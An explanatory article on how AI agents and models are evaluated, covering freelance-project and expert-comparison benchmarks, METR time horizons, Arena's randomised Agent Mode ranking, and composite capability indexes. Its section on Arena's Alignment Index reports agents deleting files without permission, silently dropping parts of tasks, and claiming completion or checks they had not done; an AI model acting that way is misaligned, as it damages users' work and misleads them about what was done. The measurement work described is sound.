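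The scoring rule has changed too. A model's score on each level depends on how efficiently it finishes compared with people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* records that in April 2026 the organisers changed the baseline on each level from the second-best person to the median person, and raised the maximum score on a level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that baseline. Both changes make high scores easier to reach, so results from before and after April aren't comparable. The higher cap presumably also lets a model offset slightly inefficient play on one level with very efficient play on another.

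A coding agent's harness may affect cost more than performance. In September 2026, Arena published *HarnessTax*, which tested 21 combinations of models and harnesses, using Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. The choice of harness could change the cost considerably even when success rates were similar. Terminal-Bench found a similar effect with open models. Running them through Claude Code and an outside provider cost far more than running them in a simpler harness, because the provider could seldom reuse its earlier processing of the same text.

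### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on 240 projects collected from freelancers who had already been paid for the work, in fields such as architecture, video and game development. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. People then compare this with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

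In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so luck can't explain the 20-point lead or the larger rise since 2025.

A simple calculation shows why this rise matters to a client. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $20, and the client spends $30 worth of time checking it. A client who tries the agent first pays $50 every time, and another $200 whenever the agent fails:

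expected cost = 50 + (1 − success rate) × 200

At a success rate of 2.5%, the expected cost is $245, so the client should go straight to the freelancer. At 41.3%, it is about $167. The break-even point is 25%, which the best agents passed in the past year. But the calculation works only if the client can tell good work from bad. An obvious failure is much less of a problem than an error the client might miss, such as a staircase in the wrong place on a building plan.

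The index gives no credit for a project that is nearly right. A client would judge the work the same way, but this scoring makes the index a poor guide to gradual progress, because an agent could improve at every part of the work for months without finishing any more projects. The 41.3% figure also doesn't mean that agents could take over that share of freelance work, since the projects are not a random sample of what freelancers do.

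### Blind comparison by experts

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) also compares agents with professionals, but most of its tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. People with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work, and supplied a finished example of each. Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's version with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

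In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The leading models have had several more releases since then, so these figures understate what agents can now do.

GDPval results usually count a tie as a success for the model. Suppose a model wins 45% of its comparisons, ties 38% and loses 17%. It "matches or beats" the expert 83% of the time, but the expert matches or beats the model 55% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, as Arena does, would give the model a score of 64%.

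GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, released within about a month of each other, both measure how often an AI system's work is as good as a professional's. The best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. The difference comes largely from the choice of work. GDPval's tasks include the files and background the model needs, and they rely more on text, which language models handle best. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects need video, sound or three-dimensional models, and one corrupt file can ruin the result. How often AI matches professionals depends heavily on the profession and the task, so neither score can be taken as a general rate.

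Blind comparison prevents graders' opinions of AI from affecting their verdicts, at least when the style of the work doesn't reveal whether a person or an AI produced it. It also requires the agent to deliver finished work from a single request. A real client would review a draft and ask for changes, so an agent that misunderstood the request could still correct its work.

### METR's time horizon

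Both tests stop at 100%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no fixed top: the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. People first work through a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and the average time of their successful attempts becomes the length of each task. A model then tries the same tasks, and a program fits a curve to its successes and failures:

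P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. As before, σ turns a number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. The formula is much like Arena's, with a task in place of the opposing model, except that the task's difficulty comes from the human time instead of from the results.

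Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and β is 0.7:

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

An 8-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take people 8 hours, though the model itself may finish one in 20 minutes. A model that always succeeds on half of these tasks and always fails on the others has the same horizon as one with a 50% chance on each.

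Many users would want to know how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99% of the time. METR doesn't report this because the estimate would require many more tasks, and very short ones. In the example, the answer depends on tasks of about five minutes, where one broken task in a hundred would spoil the estimate. METR does report an 80% horizon, which has followed a very similar trend to the 50% one.

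In METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth in a year. The best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

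### Finding tasks that are long enough

To measure a horizon of 27 hours, testers need tasks much shorter and much longer than that, and they have to pay skilled people to spend days on the longer ones. The tasks behind METR's original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). An expanded set had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

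The lack of long tasks made the results for the best models very uncertain. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warns in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* against taking the 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at November's doubling rate.

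An error in measuring the time people need for tasks affects the horizon much more than its growth rate. If every task took people twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) checked this with METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

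The trend could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The longest tasks would then seem to take less time than an ordinary professional needs, so the newest models' horizons would be too low and the real growth would be faster than reported. ErnestScribbler could not test this with the available data.

Making a task ten times longer also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. A fairly small improvement could therefore take a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a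 much larger improvement. This mainly affects how we should read the earlier part of the plot, since the leading models passed 30 minutes long ago.

A more serious limitation is that most of the tasks have results that a program can check. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain, for example. METR's November update therefore also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one task, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. A 27-hour horizon in software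 is therefore weak evidence that an agent could do 27 hours of work deciding what to research next.

### Agent Arena

Testers choose the tasks in all of these evaluations. In June 2026, Arena introduced a ranking based on tasks that users bring themselves. In Agent Mode, a user works with one agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns, and the agent can search the web, write files and run commands. The site picks the main model at random at the start and doesn't reveal it. Arena can't use the Bradley–Terry model because there is no second answer to compare, so it bases the ranking on how each session went.

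Arena's launch post for what it calls a "causal evaluation" describes a week with 160,480 tasks. Writing code made up 17.5% of them, research 10.8%, and planning and brainstorming 10.6%. Sessions averaged about 16 tool uses. In 45% of opening messages, users handed over a whole piece of work, and in another 14% they let the agent run on its own. Arena found that after the first reply, half of the users took back some control and 22% handed over more. GDPval uses a single request, so it doesn't measure these shifts in control.

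Arena began with five signals:

- **Confirmed success:** whether the user's last click on an approve or disapprove button for the task was an approval.
- **Praise versus complaint:** whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than explicit complaints.
- **Steerability:** whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- **Bash recovery:** how many further commands the agent needed after one failed through its own mistake. (Bash is a program for running typed commands.)
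- **Tool hallucination:** whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist.

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better the sessions went with a given model than they would have gone with a model drawn from a baseline mix, usually one with equal shares of every model. The estimator for model m is

effect of m = Σₘ wY / Σₘ w − Σ wY / Σ w

Y is the result of a session, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The sums marked m cover only sessions with model m, and the others cover all sessions. The weight w is q/p, where p was the probability that the site would choose the session's model and q is that model's share of the baseline mix. The weights are needed because the site may choose some models more often than others.

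Suppose there are 1,000 sessions and three models:

| Model | Sessions | Success rate | Weight | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 60% | (1/3) / (1/2) = 0.67 | +10 |
| B | 250 | 50% | (1/3) / (1/4) = 1.33 | 0 |
| C | 250 | 40% | (1/3) / (1/4) = 1.33 | −10 |

After weighting, each model counts for a third of the total, and the average success rate is 50%. Model A is 10 percentage points above it. Without the weights, A's many sessions would raise the average to 52.5% and reduce A's lead to 7.5 points, only because the site had used it more.

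Arena then takes the plain average of a model's effects over all the signals and calls it net improvement. It also gives recent sessions more weight. The formula can extend to other parts of the agent. If Arena also chose the harness at random, it could estimate each harness's effect separately from the model's. So far, the ranking covers only the main model.

IT之家 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led in the week to November 22 with a net improvement of 27.4%, plus or minus 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 19.1%, and GPT-6.2 Astra was seventh at 13.9%. These gaps are much clearer than those in Arena's text ranking, where the top ten models are nearly tied. Higher scores can also cost more. For October, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 20.4% for a median of $6.17 per task, and GPT-6.1 Sol at 13.7% for $0.75.

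### What random assignment can and can't fix

Random assignment gives every model about the same mix of users and tasks with enough sessions, so a difference in results must come from the model. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest one, and it would look worse than it is. The site also doesn't name the model, so its reputation can't affect users' verdicts.

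The comparison is fair for people who use Agent Mode with the harness Arena provides. A shopkeeper might ask a free website to build him a home page but not share his accounts with it, so the ranking would not cover work on accounts.

Randomisation also can't make up for missing feedback. Suppose two models each succeed on 60 of 100 tasks, and half of the satisfied users click "approve". With model A, half of the 40 dissatisfied users click "disapprove", giving 30 approvals and 20 disapprovals. Model B's failures are more tiresome, and three-quarters of its dissatisfied users leave without clicking, giving 30 approvals and 10 disapprovals. An evaluation that counts only tasks with feedback would put A's success rate at 60% and B's at 75%. More sessions would reduce the random error in these estimates but not the bias.

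A similar problem affected the original steerability signal, which covered only the turns after a user corrected the agent. Suppose model A needs correcting on 10 of 100 tasks and fixes 6 of them, while model B needs correcting on 40 and fixes 30. A scores 60% and B scores 75%, although A leaves 4 users with unsolved problems and B leaves 10. The site had assigned the tasks at random, but each model's mistakes determined which tasks counted. On September 30, Arena began to score every turn it could judge, so a model also gets credit for being right the first time.

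Bash recovery had the same flaw, since a model that never made a mistake had nothing to recover from. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even one unrelated to the failure. In October, Arena replaced it with bash reliability, the rate at which commands fail through the agent's fault. A model judge now decides whose fault a failure was, because the earlier rules sometimes counted an empty search result as an error.

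Arena may also switch models during a session if a response is likely to fail and leave the session unusable, according to its help page, updated on November 18. This is convenient for the user but could hide some of the worst failures, depending on which model Arena credits for the rest of the session.

The choice of signals and the decision to weight them equally are both matters of judgement. Nobody has shown that a point of praise is worth the same as a point of bash reliability. The shopkeeper doesn't care how many commands failed on the way to a correct report, though someone who pays for every command might.

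### The update of November 18

In the example with three models, A was 10 points above average. If a fourth model with a success rate of 70% joins, the average rises to 55% and A falls to +5, although A works as well as before. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, reports that Arena addressed this on November 18 by scoring models relative to a fixed set of established models. If A, B and C were that set, A would stay at +10. Readers can also switch to the raw signals.

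The same update renamed confirmed success "task completion" and dropped tool hallucination, which had saturated because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. Dropping it raised the share of the average that depends on users' reactions from three-fifths to three-quarters. Those reactions determine task completion, praise and steerability, while only bash reliability comes from the agent's work itself.

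Arena also added six narrower indexes, for agentic work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering. Readers can avoid some of the arbitrary weighting by looking only at the indexes they need. But scores can't be compared safely across the year, because the signals, the baseline and the models all changed. The leader's net improvement was 10.7% in June and 27.4% in November, which doesn't mean that the best agent became two and a half times as good.

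### Failures that users don't notice

A satisfied user may not know what the agent did. Arena found in June that agents silently dropped one part of the task in 8% of requests with several parts. A user who doesn't notice may click "approve", and the agent then gets credit for work it skipped.

In October 2026, Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index for problems of this kind. It covers three failures: acting beyond what the user asked for or allowed, claiming that a task is complete when it isn't, and attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts. The first version compared 27 models in 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even so, Arena found leading models deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they hadn't.

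At first, the method relied on users to object, so it missed failures they hadn't seen. Since November 17, according to Releasebot, model judges from several laboratories have read every sampled session in full, including the commands and their results. Arena counts a failure only if most judges agree.

The judges follow written principles for doubtful cases. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled yet and the agent schedules it, the judges count that as an unauthorised action, because asking about a task is not an instruction to do it. If a user wants slides covering all eight points in some notes and the agent delivers slides covering seven, they count that as deceptive completion, even if the agent never wrote "done". Some people would call this carelessness instead of deception, so readers should check the definitions before drawing conclusions about a model's honesty.

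Measured failure rates rose for most models after the change, but the models' ranking stayed broadly the same. The judges were now looking at more of each session and applying stricter rules, so the higher rates don't mean that agents had become worse.

A majority vote among judges is most useful when failures are rare. Suppose each of three judges wrongly flags 5% of good sessions and catches 70% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, the majority wrongly flags 0.7% of good sessions and catches 78% of bad ones. With 1,000 sessions, 20 of them bad, a single judge would raise 49 false alarms and catch 14 failures. The majority would raise about 7 false alarms and catch about 16 failures. Real judges share some of their mistakes, so the improvement should be smaller.

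The Alignment Index is separate from Agent Arena's main ranking, so an agent can rank first without doing well on the index. Both are relevant to anyone who lets an agent work on files that have no backup.

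## Combining many tests into one capability score

Models released years apart have rarely taken the same tests. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, before GPQA, FrontierMath or the Remote Labor Index existed, and testers have little reason to run Claude Fable 5.2 on GLUE. Even when two models have taken the same test, the test may be too easy or too hard to distinguish them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a commonsense test from 2019.

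A composite index is one number computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis each publish one, but they handle missing and saturated tests differently.

### Why a plain average fails

Suppose three models have results on one or both of two tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | no result | 50% |
| Middle | 88% | 12% | 50% |
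| New | no result | 73% | 73% |

The old and middle models have the same average, although the middle one scored far higher on the only test they share. Its score on the hard test, which the old model didn't take, pulled its average down. With this kind of average, a developer could raise a model's score by leaving out the tests it does badly on.

Filling the gaps would not be enough, because averaging in tests near their ceiling shrinks the differences between models on the other tests. If two models both score 99% on four old tests but 30% and 60% on a new one, their averages are 85.2% and 91.2%, so a 30-point difference on the new test becomes a six-point difference in the average.

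### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, as in Arena's formulas. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, and gentle when they range from easy to very hard.

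Apart from the slope, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent. It also resembles item response theory, which educational testers use to jointly estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions.

The formula can compare the old and new models in the example even though they have no test in common. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both slopes be 1 and the easy test's difficulty be 0.

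1. The old model scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability is 0.
2. The middle model scores 88% there. Since σ(2) = 0.88, its capability is 2.
3. The middle model scores only 12% on the hard test. Since σ(−2) = 0.12, the hard test's difficulty must be 2 units above the model's capability, or 4.
4. The new model scores 73% on the hard test. Since σ(1) = 0.73, its capability is 5.

The new model is therefore 5 units ahead of the old one. The formula also predicts the missing results, with the old model scoring about 2% on the hard test and the new model scoring 99% on the easy one.

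The comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 20% on the hard test because some of the questions had leaked into its training data, the hard test would seem easier, and the new model's capability score would fall from 5 to 4.4 even though its own results were the same. With real data, many models link the benchmarks, so one odd result distorts the scores less.

Saturated tests also have almost no influence on a strong model's capability score. On the easy test, for example, a rise in capability from 5 to 6 would lift the expected score only from 99.3% to 99.8%.

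Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover less than a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark, even after the researchers excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They used a program to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

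As with Arena's ratings, the scale has to be set by hand. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in its public index, which has no maximum. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks. A value means little by itself, but readers can relate it to test results. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index of 142, and Epoch AI lists its scores as 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

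Researchers can use the long scale to answer questions that no single test could. GPT-4, for instance, led the index for about a year after its release, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. Ho and colleagues also estimate that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast in the spring of 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on the paper's original scale. However, when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time, so this result needs support from other evidence.

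Ho and colleagues tested the index by using it to predict METR's time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is limited support for the index, because both measures have risen with almost every generation of models and would correlate for that reason alone.

### Problems the formula doesn't solve

The predicted scores run from 0% to 100%, but in real results lucky guesses raise the lowest scores and faulty answer keys lower the highest. A new benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when every model scores near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

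The formula also counts each benchmark as one result, however many questions it has. If someone split MMLU into two similar halves and entered them separately, MMLU would get about twice the weight, even though the models and questions were the same. Using results for individual questions would avoid this, but many developers publish only total scores.

Some of the scores come from developers, who may report only flattering ones. Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit this bias. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, those models are further behind the closed ones than their scores indicate. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, paid for the paper, though Epoch has full rights over the index and publishes its code.

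A model's score can change after publication because new results change the fit for every model. Epoch first scored GPT-6 Astra at 166, but the score had risen to 169 by the time Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it in November. It is therefore best to compare scores from the same day.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis avoids missing results by running every model on the same tests itself. Its index is a weighted average, with a quarter of the weight on each of four categories. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1:

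| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Completes tasks from business projects lasting several weeks | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out office processes across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
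| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks from a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Completes scientific tasks from a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, with a third of the weight on not making things up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard questions on many subjects | 10% |

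CritPt's hard subset has 40 problems and HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, but they have the same weight, so one of CritPt's physics problems counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. Similarly, the tiny WNLI task had a ninth of the weight in GLUE.

AA-Briefcase produces a rating based partly on model judges' comparisons of two pieces of work. Artificial Analysis converts this rating for its index by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. AA-Briefcase has a 15% weight, so an extra 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. The company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so that models added later don't change its index score. Epoch leaves such ratings out because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

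Artificial Analysis deals with saturation by replacing tests in its index. In the June 2026 version, an adaptation of GDPval had the largest weight, 20%. Artificial Analysis has since removed it, as it did GPQA Diamond. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August and Claude Fable 5.2 with 65 in November, but the two-point difference does not measure how much the best model improved.

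The weights are a judgement about what matters. In an example from the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 overall, 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. An office that does no scientific work would find the knowledge-work score more useful than the total. Artificial Analysis now also publishes indexes for particular professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives AA-Briefcase 30% of the weight in the finance and accounting index, twice its share of the main index.

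### Is there one general capability?

A single capability score makes sense only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and they do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers use factor analysis and related methods to estimate how much of the variation in scores one underlying factor could explain. Their estimates vary widely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes 90% of the variation in 19 models' scores on five tests to one component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives 75% for 156 models on ten tests, and *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) gives 66% for 591 models on 12 tests. In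 people, a general factor typically explains 40–60% of the variation in mental test scores.

These percentages depend on which tests the researchers include. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest component explains

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variation. Five completely unrelated tests would still give 20%, and a figure of 90% requires an average correlation of about 0.88. The study with this result also found a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, which was not among its five tests. (The study accepted as few as five models for a correlation, so the 0.04 may be a fluke.)

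The correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. Among children aged 3 to 15, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds the correlation nearly disappears. Release date has a similar effect in a sample that runs from GPT-2 to the latest Claude. Epoch warns that models released far apart in time will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. The high correlations are good evidence that a newer model will usually be better all round, but much weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare.

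Other results suggest that capability has more than one dimension. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, roughly corresponding to comprehension, predicting text and reasoning, which explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. Even in the study of 591 models, one factor fitted the data poorly, and the researchers had to add a smaller factor covering specialised knowledge, reading and writing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found that the number of parameters explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor, so the factor reflects more than model size.

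Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains in the data behind Epoch's own index after removing the general component, which explained about half of the variation. The next component was only borderline significant, but models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and bad at vision and mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on a test of recognising places from pictures.

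Such differences can reverse a ranking. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on an index that uses only software benchmarks. A company that used the general index to choose a programming assistant would pick the wrong model.

In its essay, Epoch describes two possible reasons why one component explains so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents apparently did not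 make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

This matters most for tasks that no developer has prepared for, such as handling a shop's peculiar way of recording returns. If the deep explanation is right, a model with a high index should also do well on such a task, whereas under the contingent one its score is little guide. Researchers could test this by giving models an unusual task and checking whether the results follow the general index, but outsiders can't see a model's training data, so they don't know what is unusual for it. The critics of "general" benchmarks therefore still have a point, because these indexes predict results on tests like those that went into them, and how well they predict results on other tests is an open question.

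### The same models in November 2026

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score soon afterwards. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the model's score on Artificial Analysis' own index as 65, the highest of 74 models. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 on that index, slightly above the median of 40.

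Muse Wonder placed ahead of Fable 5.2 in Arena's text ranking, but the two are practically tied. IT之家 lists Muse Wonder fourth with 1511 ± 6 and Fable 5.2 seventh with 1503 ± 9, and the margin of error on that 8-point gap is about 11 points. Arena's own page has Fable 5.2 one point lower, in eighth place. No OpenAI model was in the top ten.

Different versions or settings explain little of this. Arena and Artificial Analysis both ran Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, so a lower setting did not hurt its text ranking. Both tested the ordinary Muse Wonder, not Muse Wonder Full. Arena lists it at maximum effort, and a lower setting at Artificial Analysis could account for part of its 21-point deficit there. GPT-6.2 Astra had only just entered Arena's web and agent rankings, so it may have had too few votes to appear in the text ranking. But its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, already had over 9,000 votes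 in web development and wasn't in the text top ten either.

The Artificial Analysis index uses much larger tasks than Arena's text ranking, which Arena describes as a test of everyday chat. A task from the index took Fable 5.2 about 44 minutes and cost $26.54, while the model's median cost per task in the text ranking was $0.24. When Arena's users bring bigger jobs, their verdicts are closer to the indexes. Fable 5.2 came first in web development, where GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth and Muse Wonder was outside the top ten, and it also led the agent ranking by a wide margin. The disagreement between the text ranking and the indexes is therefore not simply a difference between human judgment and test scores.

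Many chat prompts are also too easy to separate the models. Mowshowitz writes that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also presents Fable 5.2 as a model for the hardest technical problems. Easy prompts would explain why it is level with Muse Wonder, but not why Gemini 4 Carbon is 24 points ahead of it, because the margin of error on that gap is only about 13 points. Voters must prefer something about Gemini's answers.

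Arena rankings seem to depend partly on voters' taste. Arena ranks a version of ChatGPT-4o from March 2025 in 101st place, above GPT-5.2 (108th) and GPT-5 (113th), both at high effort. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 is 0.88 units more capable than GPT-4o, which is over a year and a half of progress at the average rate they measured. The versions of GPT-4o may differ, but a newer one would have to be much better to close that gap, so voters probably like the older model's conversational style.

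A small advantage in taste can outweigh a large one in ability when few prompts are hard. Suppose a tenth of chat prompts are hard, and Fable 5.2 beats Muse Wonder on 70% of those. Muse Wonder would still finish 8 points ahead by winning only 53.5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but they show how both indexes and the text ranking could be accurate about what they measure. For a window notice, the shopkeeper may as well use Muse Wonder, which costs less than half as much per task on Arena. For his April report, the agent ranking and the two indexes are better guides.

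A model's work still needs checking even when the model has a high capability score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.
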